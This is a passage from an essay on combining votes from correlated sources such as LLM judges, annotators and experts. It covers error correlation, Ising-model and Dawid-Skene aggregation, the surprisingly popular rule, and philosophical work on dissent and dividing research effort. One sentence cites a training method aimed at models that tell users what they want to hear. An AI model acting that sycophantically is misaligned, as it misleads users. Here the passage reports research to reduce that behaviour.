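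Grouping errors are especially harmful to rare knowledge. Suppose only two botanists have recorded a plant in a certain valley, and a system requires two independent sources. If it wrongly treats one report as a copy of the other, it will discard the record.

### Choosing sources that make different errors

A developer can also look for sources whose errors are less correlated. Kohli calculates that lowering the average correlation among the nine models from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5.

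Buying from several companies is not enough to get independent sources. In Kohli's main dataset, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family left seven models but lowered the effective number to 1.93.

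*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are substantially more correlated when the models are more accurate, or when they share a developer or base architecture. A panel of the most accurate models may therefore start with fewer errors but be worse at correcting them.

Different evidence may help more than different models. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide whether speakers in recordings of city council meetings were officials or members of the public. They ran it in three ways: with a fixed set of example clips, with clips of people who had spoken at around the same time in the same meeting, and with audio of the speakers immediately before and after.

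The three methods were right about 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the 1,761 speakers, and their majority vote was right about 87.7%. Voting helped even though all three methods relied on the same model, probably because they were about equally accurate and used different evidence. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to that method. The majority vote would have reached 94.3% if the errors had been fully independent, so correlated errors removed most of the possible gain. The improvement over the best single method could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but the improvements over the other two are unlikely to be.

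### Modelling the dependence

A system can extract more information from its sources' votes if it accounts for how those sources depend on each other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the Ising model, a tool from physics that describes many interacting yes-or-no variables. The model gives each LLM judge a tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges a coupling, which is positive if their yes votes tend to go together. Without being given the correct answers, the method estimates these numbers from a large set of votes by alternately guessing the answers and refitting the model.

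The paper works through a case in which three language models act as judges and vote 0 or 1. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judge 2 usually differs from them. Before the vote, both answers are equally likely. Judge 1 then votes 0, and judges 2 and 3 vote 1.

| Probability of the vote | If the answer is 0 | If the answer is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 votes 0 | 0.085 | 0.720 |
| Judge 2 votes 1 | 0.028 | 0.383 |
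| Judge 3 votes 1 | 0.980 | 0.255 |
| All three votes, assuming independence | 0.0023 | 0.0702 |
| All three votes, actual | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |

The three votes together are 25 times as likely if the answer is 0 as if it is 1, so the probability of 0 is 96.2% and the outvoted judge is almost certainly right. If we assumed the votes were independent, we would multiply the first three rows to get their joint probability. The same votes would then seem about 30 times as likely if the answer is 1, and we would put the probability of 1 at 96.8%.

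The product is misleading mainly because of judges 2 and 3. When the answer is 1, each of them votes 1 fairly often, but both vote 1 in only 0.03% of these cases, compared with about 10% if their votes were independent.

This case is unusual because judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right, but the same thing can happen with better judges. On a later poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues describe two judges that tend to agree when the answer is 0 and disagree when it is 1. For example, suppose three judges screen comments, half of which are toxic, and each judge is right 60% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 both react to slurs, so they both flag the 40% of harmless comments that merely quote one, and neither flags the rest. Toxic comments are more varied, and both judges flag only 20% of them. Judge 2 alone flags another 40%, and judge 3 alone flags the remaining 40%. Judge 1's errors are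 independent of the other two judges' errors.

If judge 1 passes a comment that the other two flag, there is a 75% chance the comment is harmless, because this pattern occurs for 24% of harmless comments (0.6 × 0.4) but only 8% of toxic ones (0.4 × 0.2). If we assumed the judges were independent, we would put that chance at 40%.

In tests with six judges, the Ising model was right more often than a simple majority vote on all three tasks: 90% against 80% on whether a passage answered a question, 79% against 69% on toxicity, and 68% against 60% on whether a summary was correct. The toxicity result does not show that the method recovers minority views, because a comment counted as toxic in the answer key if at least half of its annotators had labeled it toxic.

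Kohli is more pessimistic. Established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent models. Weights based on error correlations raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on one dataset but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another. Part of the difference is that the full Ising model can use a pair's agreement as evidence, while Kohli's methods only gave some votes more weight. But a simpler Ising model that also only weights votes beat the majority by 4 to 8 points, so the gain probably also depends on the task and the judges.

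*CARE* (2026) models a different kind of dependence, in which features such as an answer's length or style influence many judges at once. It estimates these influences separately from the answer's quality, again without needing to know the correct answers. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

These methods learn from patterns across many items, so they are less useful for rare material. The best Ising results on passages used 2,500 items. A small dialect may supply only 50, too few to show how the judges err on it, and a model fitted to all the data will mostly reflect how they err on the standard language. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* therefore distinguishes judges that fail together everywhere from judges that fail together on one vulnerable subgroup. An average correlation can hide failures confined to a subgroup, so a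 developer who wants to protect a dialect should measure error correlation on that dialect. This requires perhaps 200 to 300 items, the number at which Kohli's estimates became stable, with answers that someone has checked by means other than a vote.

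## How to tell an expert minority from a mistaken one

In an unweighted vote, five people who half remember a timetable can overrule the one person who has read it. The obvious remedy is to give more reliable sources more weight, and if the sources are independent, there is an exact formula for how much more.

### The optimal weights

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. A source that is right 60% of the time is 1.5 times as likely to vote for an answer if it is true as if it is false, so its vote multiplies the odds on that answer by 1.5. In general, a source with competence p multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each vote therefore gets the weight

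w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derived this rule, and under these conditions no other rule is right more often.

An expert who is right 95% of the time has a weight of ln 19, or 2.94. A source that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.405. If seven such sources contradict the expert, their combined weight is 2.84, and she still has a 53% chance of being right. An eighth raises their total to 3.24, which exceeds her weight and overrules her. A source that is right half the time has zero weight, and one that is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it supports.

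*Beyond Majority Voting* extends the formula to questions with K options, where the weight becomes ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). A source that answers four-option questions correctly 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.69, although 40% accuracy on yes-or-no questions would be worse than guessing.

The weights are sensitive to small errors in p. If the expert's true competence is 0.90, six of the weaker sources are enough to outweigh her, but if it is 0.99, it takes twelve. The weights also assume that the sources are independent, so seven sources that copied one another should count for far less than seven independent ones.

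### Estimating competence

Berend and Sapir point out in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* that a decision maker seldom knows everyone's competence. The simplest way to estimate it is to mix in test questions with known answers, but short tests are imprecise. If an annotator gets 18 of 20 right, her true competence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.97, so her vote could be worth from two to nearly nine votes from a source with a competence of 0.6. If she gets all 20 right, the formula gives her infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which lowers the estimate to 21/22 and the weight to 3.04.

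Competence also varies by topic. A source that is right on 95% of questions about a standard language and 55% of those about a dialect should have a weight of 2.94 on the first and 0.20 on the second. Separate track records would show this difference, but each topic would need its own test questions, and hardly anyone knows the answers when the knowledge is rare.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that needs no known answers. They had in mind doctors who assess the same patients and disagree. It works as follows:

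1. Guess the right answer for each item, usually from the shares of the vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct. For each source, work out how often it gives each answer when the right answer is "yes" and when it is "no". Also work out how common each answer is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item, so that accurate sources count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

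*A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends the method to language models and uses the probabilities they assign to answers instead of bare votes.

The method can recover the right answer from an outvoted minority if the majority is merely careless. Suppose five annotators answer yes-or-no questions independently, with two right 95% of the time and three right 60% of the time. The careful two agree on about 90% of items, while any two of the careless three agree on only 52%. Given enough items, the method detects this pattern and gives the careful pair enough weight to outvote the other three.

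The method fails when the majority shares a gap in its knowledge. Suppose a specialist labels all 100 items correctly, while four generalists get 80 right and make the same mistake on the other 20. In step 1, the majority's answers become the guesses. In step 2, the generalists get perfect scores and the specialist gets 80%, because she is marked wrong on the 20 items that only she labeled correctly. Repeating the steps reinforces this ranking. The assumption of independence makes the problem worse. Four independent sources with 80% accuracy would all be wrong together on fewer than two items in a thousand, so the method assigns a much higher probability to one source being wrong 20 times than to four sources being wrong together 20 times.

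One of the methods in *Beyond Majority Voting* is circular in the same way. It picks answers from patterns of agreement among models, treats those answers as correct, and scores each model against them. With four models, the method still raised accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test from 89.3% under majority voting to 90.4%. On questions where at least two of the models had chosen the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%.

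### Goldman's tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two experts disagree, and a layperson who cannot follow the technical evidence has to decide which to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the layperson can use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's objections
- whether other experts agree
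- appraisals of the experts by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of bias, such as a financial interest
- the experts' track records

Judging expertise by agreement or credentials can bring back the circularity, because the people who agree or who award the credentials may share the majority's mistake. Goldman points out that extra supporters add no evidence if they would have followed their leader whether or not the leader was right.

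In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. A layperson who can't calculate when the next eclipse will be can still check an expert's prediction by looking at the sky on the predicted day.

The relevant record for a lone dissenter is how often its earlier dissents proved right, which can be very different from its overall accuracy. Suppose a source is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the majority answer among the other sources is right on 99%. If their errors are independent, the source is right in only 16% of the cases where it disagrees with the majority.

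### The surprisingly popular rule

Another approach also asks each source to predict how others will answer, and it needs neither a track record nor known answers. Drazen Prelec of MIT told Scientific American, in *Hive Mind*, that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is held by small groups. People in such a group often realise that most others lack their evidence, and their predictions can reveal this.

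*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. The surprisingly popular rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they expect to be outvoted. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose 80% of people vote yes and predict that 95% will do so, while the other 20% vote no and predict that 80% will vote yes. The average prediction is then 92% for yes and 8% for no. "No" gets 20% of the votes, so a rule that selects the answer with more votes than people predicted would choose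 it.

This works because more people would vote yes in a world where Philadelphia is the capital than in one where it is not, though yes might win in both. Voters are unsure which world they live in, so they predict a share of yes votes between the shares in those two worlds. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share is the lower of the two, so yes gets fewer votes than people predicted, even if it wins a large majority.

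Asking people how confident they are is not enough to tell an expert minority from a mistaken one. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical questions on which everyone reasons perfectly. The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
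| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different predictions, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

The proof that the rule works requires a large group of people who answer honestly and share the same background beliefs about how likely each answer is and how the vote would split in either case. Even then, the rule finds only the answer that the group's evidence supports, so it would not have helped the economists who all read the same misleading bank figures. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives a counterexample with three possible answers in which the rule fails even among ideal reasoners.

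### How well it works with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. A reduction of that size would raise the accuracy of a vote that is right 80% of the time to about 84%. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most people predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

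The artworks show how majority voting can suppress a rare category. Most people know that works worth more than $30,000 are rare, so they tend to guess low, and a vote counts this shared assumption once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring about 25% of the votes for a high price instead of 50%.

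The rule has done less well at predicting future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, describe an earlier test on American football in which the rule did worse than a majority vote, even among self-declared experts. They then ran three preregistered studies, with the analysis plans published in advance.

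In the football study, the rule was right on 51.4% of games and the majority on 53.9%. But among knowledgeable participants, the rule did slightly better than the majority. It was right on 130 of 216 games against 127.5 among people who had scored well on a football quiz (a tie counted as half), 91 of 110 election races against 87.5 among people who had done well on a politics quiz, and 313 of 465 games against 306.5 among basketball enthusiasts. Across these three groups, the rule was right 67.5% of the time and majority voting 65.9%. A public statistical forecast beat the rule in all three studies.

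Asking participants to rate their own expertise worked poorly compared with giving them a quiz. Among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got 79 races right and the majority got 85.

A likely reason for the weak results is that the rule can uncover knowledge only if someone has it, and nobody knows next week's score in the way that some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* proposes a related method that weights people by their predictions about others, and it also predicts little benefit on easy questions, where most people are already experts.

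The rule is hard to apply to rankings in practice, because even five items can be ordered in 120 ways and nobody can predict how popular each ordering will be. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore adapts the rule to work with partial votes and predictions.

### Applying the rule to language models

A single language model also tends to favor familiar answers. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, corrected for this by dividing an answer's probability given the question by its probability given only a question mark. "Amsterdam" is a common answer to questions about Dutch cities, so "The Hague" can score higher on a question about the seat of government even if the model assigns it a lower probability. This method raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions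 about popular misconceptions, but Goel tested it on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are now very old.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that correcting for a similar bias helped weak models most. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-7B improved from 31.2% to 43.4%, while the stronger Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 62.1% to 65.0%.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied the original surprisingly popular rule to five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They asked each model to answer each yes-or-no question 25 times and to predict what percentage of language models would answer yes. On four sets of questions, neither this rule nor any of four other voting rules was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models predicted each other's answers well, but their confidence was a poor indicator of whether their own answers were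 correct. The rule depends on a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the others will not, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that groups of models rarely contain such a minority.

Their paper contradicts itself about 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. The main text reports that the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, while an appendix reports large gains from the rule. For individual models, the rule was right between 8% and 29% of the time, about as often as the majority, which fits the main text. But reversing almost any rule would have looked good on this exam, because its makers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong.

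*Beyond Majority Voting* calculates the predictions from how often one model's answer accompanies another's across many questions, instead of asking for them. In a simulation with two options and four independent models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time and the majority 85.1%. The rule discounts agreement between accurate models because they tend to agree, which makes their agreement unsurprising. The paper therefore inverts the rule and subtracts the predictions that would have followed if each model had given a different answer. This version was right 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best single model.

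We can learn little from this result about misleading questions, for which Prelec and colleagues designed their rule. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can expect the majority to get that question wrong, but a correlation across thousands of questions doesn't show whether the majority is wrong about any particular one.

Developers can also use the same idea as a training reward. Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear, but notes that it works less well when respondents give the same answer for different reasons, as models can. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trains models with a related score. That score guarantees honesty only if all participants start from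 the same beliefs, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic.

### Overturning a majority of models

The more promising methods examine the reasons behind the votes. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those, about a quarter.

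He and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when to side with the lone model. In one, GPT-4o read the debate and decided. In the other, a small statistical classifier used 22 features of the debate, such as how much support each side's arguments received and whether the minority had introduced new arguments.

| Method | Correct minorities accepted (of 175) | Other minorities accepted (of 511) | Net gain |
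|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −336 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −24 |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +30 |

The judge found more of the correct minorities than the classifier did, but it did more harm than good. As with the warning signs discussed earlier, a method's value depends on how much more likely it is to accept a correct minority than any other minority. Here, that ratio had to exceed 2.9 for a method to do more good than harm. The judge's ratio was 2.2, and the classifier's was about 13.

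The classifier's gain was 1.7 percentage points over all the questions. That figure is probably slightly too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each of six benchmarks using the same data on which they scored the results. With a single cut-off for all six, also chosen on those data, the gain was 1.1 points. The results also varied by type of question. All 11 reversals were correct on grade-school mathematics, but only three of five were correct on commonsense questions. An arithmetic mistake is easier to expose in a debate than a mistaken view of what is plausible.

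*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* examines the arguments in more detail. Its system, AgentAuditor, breaks each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches wherever the models disagree. Another model, the auditor, then compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported branch.

Where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor recovered 65% of the correct answers on grade-school mathematics and 82% on competition problems. Overall accuracy was about 3.2 percentage points higher than with majority voting, so the auditor corrected the majority more often than it wrongly overruled it. It had learned from examples with known answers, including some chosen because the most popular answer was wrong. The experiments used models of only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger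 models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Other models sometimes support an answer that is in the minority within one model. *LLMs as a Jury* took 12 candidate answers from a single model and chose among them by their agreement with other models. On one benchmark, this method was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the model's own answers. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors.

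### When correct dissent is rare

In He and colleagues' debates, one in four lone answers was right. A developer who screens claims that contradict a large majority may find that far fewer are right. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 dissenting claims are right, and that a check passes 80% of the right claims and 5% of the wrong ones. It would then pass 16 right claims and 49 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
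|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting claims | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Accepted by the check | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Rejected by the check | 4 | 931 | 935 |

Only 16 of the 65 accepted claims, or about 25%, are right. The check has raised that share from 2%, but a developer who adds all 65 to a dataset still adds 49 false claims. For at least half of the accepted claims to be right, the check could accept no more than 1.6% of the false claims it tests.

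The same check would do much better on the 686 split votes, where it would accept 140 correct minority answers and about 26 wrong ones, making 85% of its acceptances right. A method's accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy where correct dissent is rarer.

A second check with the same error rates would leave about 13 correct claims and two or three false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Another language model trained on similar text would probably pass many of the same 49 falsehoods, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as an original document or a person with first-hand knowledge. This takes more work per claim, but only 65 claims need it instead of 1,000.

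## Why dissent can be worth keeping even when it is usually wrong

In the last example, only 20 of 1,000 dissenting claims were right, and a good check still let through three false claims for every true one. A developer could reasonably ask why such material is worth keeping. Some philosophers study what a person should believe when others disagree. Others study how a community should treat its dissenters, and they have found more reasons to keep dissent than to believe it.

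### One accountant against ten

Suppose eleven equally skilled accountants work through the same ledger. Ten conclude that the firm made a profit, but the eleventh, Maria, concludes that it made a loss. Philosophers call people with the same evidence and ability "epistemic peers", and disagree about how confident Maria should remain.

According to conciliationism, Maria should move towards her colleagues' view. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues describe this as the standard position in *The Mix Matters*. Adam Elga and David Christensen both defended it in 2007. Elga would have Maria ask what chance she would have given herself, before anyone opened the ledger, of being right in a dispute like this one. Against a single peer, the answer is 50%. Christensen adds that she can't use her own calculation as proof that the peer made a mistake, because she could then dismiss anyone who disagreed with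 her.

Maria is much less likely to be right if ten peers disagree with her. If each accountant is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, one peer's vote cancels hers, and each of the other nine multiplies the odds against her by nine. She then has about one chance in 387 million of being right.

Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the ledger. If the entries add up to a loss, Maria has responded correctly to the evidence and her colleagues have not, which should count for something. But her calculation would seem just as sound to her if it contained a mistake. Kelly also accepts that the agreement of many independent peers can outweigh the original evidence, so on his view Maria could more easily justify disagreeing with one colleague than with ten. Conciliationism, for its part, seems to require its own supporters to become less confident in it, because capable philosophers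 reject it.

These figures change if nine of the ten accountants copied the tenth's answer. Kelly holds that the number of people who agree means little unless they reached their views independently, and on that view Maria faces one opponent and has a 50% chance of being right. Jennifer Lackey disputes this in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), because people who rely on someone else's work can still be able to notice what is wrong with it.

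For example, suppose the nine read through the tenth accountant's working, and each has a 20% chance of noticing a mistake if there is one. All nine would miss a mistake only 13% of the time. If none of them objects, Maria's chance of being right falls from 50% to 12%. If they copied the answer without reading the working, her chance stays at 50%.

Extra supporters strengthen the case for a claim to the extent that they would have objected if it were wrong. *Value of Independence between Experts* similarly argues that no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable, and that a group guards against error by examining a claim from a wider range of critical viewpoints.

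On any of these views, Maria should trust the answer of ten careful, independent colleagues over her own, but the firm may still have reasons to keep her calculation on file.

### Mill's reasons for hearing a false opinion

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reasons for keeping dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). A suppressed opinion may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes they are infallible. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it, and may eventually forget what it means.

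The last two reasons apply even to dissent that is completely wrong. Mill thought people could not be as sure of Newton's physics if nobody had been free to question it. But he did not want every dispute to last forever, and he expected more questions to be settled as humanity improved.

Mill's argument against censorship did not require him to decide how much effort an unpopular idea deserves, but a laboratory with a limited budget or a developer with a limited number of expert reviewers has to.

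### Dividing the work

Philip Kitcher considers how scientists should divide their effort among competing theories in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He begins with the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured this theory in the 1770s, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. If they had all worked only on the theory that looked best at the time, nobody would have developed its replacement.

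In a simple version of Kitcher's argument, ten teams want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A has a 60% chance of being sound and method B has a 30% chance, but they can't both be sound. Each team that uses a sound method has an independent 50% chance of success.

| Teams on method A | Teams on method B | Chance that some team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 85.8% |
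| 5 | 5 | 87.2% |

Any team that asks only which method is more likely to work will choose method A. If all ten teams choose it, the community fails 40% of the time. The community does much better if five teams try method B, even though those five will probably fail.

Kitcher suggested that ambition can correct this. A scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to try the neglected method, because fewer others are using it. In this example, if each team maximises its own chance of being first, seven will choose A and three will choose B. That is close to the best possible division, though no team is aiming for it.

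### How a well-connected group can settle too early

Kitcher's teams know the odds from the start, but real researchers have to learn which method is better, partly from one another. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, modelled this in 2007. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with a group of clinicians who have two drugs. Everyone knows that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the clinicians know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation then runs as follows:

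1. Each clinician starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better.
2. Clinicians whose belief is above 0.5 give the new drug to 1,000 patients. The others use the old drug.
3. Each clinician updates this belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until everyone uses the old drug or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

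Clinicians learn nothing from using the old drug, because everyone already knows how well it works. If they all go back to it, they stop learning about the new drug and never discover their mistake.

This can easily happen when the drugs are so similar. About 46% of the time, a batch of 1,000 patients on the new drug will include fewer than 500 successes. Each success multiplies a clinician's odds that the new drug is better by 0.501/0.499, and each failure divides them by the same amount. A batch with 485 successes therefore lowers the odds by about 11%. That is enough to lower a clinician's belief from 0.52 to 0.49, at which point she stops testing the drug.

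If every clinician sees every result, one unlucky batch can lead everyone who only slightly favoured the new drug to stop testing it, unless better results offset the batch. If the clinicians are arranged in a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, most never see that batch. They keep testing the drug, and their later results can correct the error. In simulations with ten clinicians, switching from full contact to a ring raises the chance that the group settles on the better drug from about 89% to 97%.

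The ring is much slower, however, and only slightly more accurate. With 100 clinicians, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the fully connected group settled on the better drug 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time. The connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977.

They also found that limiting contact helps only when the problem is hard. They varied the success rate, the number of patients and the number of clinicians, and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. With ten clinicians and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. At that success rate, only about 5% of batches would have fewer than 500 successes. The advantage was also smaller in large groups and with large batches, because the clinicians had enough data to avoid being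 misled. Full contact was never more accurate than the ring, but in most cases it was just as accurate and much faster.

Rosenstock and colleagues note that it would be odd to share less data when good data are scarce. They suggest that some researchers could keep testing the less promising option, or that everyone could demand more evidence before giving it up. Either change protects that option without hiding anyone's results, and seems better suited to an AI developer than deliberately keeping people uninformed.

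*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of the field, also gives the difficulty of the problem a central place. Several experiments with people have found that limiting information can improve a group's search for a good solution by making its members try different things. But the benefit comes from disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends, which philosophers call "transient diversity". *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) found a similar middle ground in a different simulation. Groups with very little social influence learned too slowly, those with a moderate amount corrected their errors faster, and those with a lot tended to spread errors or split into lasting factions.

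Evidence from groups of language models is mixed. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) started groups with the same models and the same initial answers, and varied only who could communicate with whom. Fully connected and hierarchical groups improved most, while rings and sparse networks improved more gradually. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026), temporary dissent helped groups of GPT-4o-mini, as theories of transient diversity predict. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it helped only if the models revised their underlying views as well as giving more varied answers. Both are old, fairly small models, so stronger ones may behave differently.

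### The ulcer bacterium

Zollman's historical example is the discovery of the cause of stomach ulcers. For much of the 20th century, most doctors blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers, and they later won a Nobel Prize.

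In Zollman's account, Palmer's study was too influential. It convinced so many researchers that they stopped looking for bacteria, much as the clinicians in his model stop testing the new drug. If fewer people had read it, the correct theory might have been accepted sooner.

However, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, found that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published anything about it. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it in any detail. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145 of the papers.

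Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the theory's decline. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgery that reduced stomach acid worked well, and doctors increasingly attributed ulcers to stress. The search did not cover research in other languages, where the theory may have had more support. But in the literature it did cover, the theory had declined before Palmer's study, so the study can't have caused the decline.

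Wide circulation should also have made Palmer's error easier to find. A 1940 study he cited had already warned about this type of stain. Radomski and colleagues argue that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find, partly because a misleading result usually starts a controversy instead of ending one.

The ulcer case is therefore weak evidence for limiting communication but much better evidence for Kitcher's point about dividing effort. Almost nobody worked on the correct theory for decades, although some philosophers argue that it was still worth pursuing in the 1950s.

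### When sensible individuals make a poor group

Kitcher's teams would do badly if each sensibly chose the method most likely to work. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) generalises this point. Using four criteria of rationality, it proves that individuals can meet a criterion when their group does not, and the reverse. Advice that is good for one scientist may therefore not be good for a scientific community.

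Zollman gives an example in which people try to work out whether a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person in turn draws three marbles in private and then announces a guess. Suppose the first three people say "red", and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so at least three of the six marbles drawn by the first and fourth people are red. The second and third announcements tip the evidence towards red, so the fourth person also says "red".

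Everyone further down the line will reason the same way, so their announcements will reveal almost nothing about what they drew. The whole line can be wrong even if all the draws together clearly point to blue. Economists call this an information cascade. The group would do better if people announced what they drew instead of what they concluded. For the same reason, annotators who see earlier labels may reach a broad consensus that reflects only two or three people's evidence.

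In experiments, some people announce the colour they drew even when it contradicts the earlier guesses, which helps everyone who guesses after them. Zollman notes that these people may be acting altruistically rather than irrationally. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are also sceptical of real-world examples in which irrational people supposedly form a rational group. They argue that we can better understand information cascades as a problem of cooperation.

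Justin and colleagues connect these group effects to Maria's problem. They simulated fully connected groups of 3 to 12 scientists choosing between two methods with success rates of 50.1% and 50%. In some groups, the scientists averaged their beliefs with their peers' after each round, as conciliationism recommends. In others, they shared data but ignored each other's opinions.

When the scientists always used the method they thought was better, those who averaged their beliefs settled on the right one significantly less often, because they all held the same opinion and so tested the same method. This disadvantage disappeared when each scientist had a 0.5% chance per round of trying the other method. Stubborn opinions had helped only by keeping both methods under test, and a little deliberate exploration did that too.

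Justin and colleagues conclude that we should separate what people believe from what they investigate. For example, Maria can accept that the firm probably made a profit and still ask someone to check page 40 of the ledger.

### What people at the margins may know

The dissenters discussed so far were ordinary group members who happened to draw a different marble or choose a different method. Standpoint epistemology, which feminist philosophers developed, holds that some dissenters are especially likely to know what others miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, identify three claims its supporters share.

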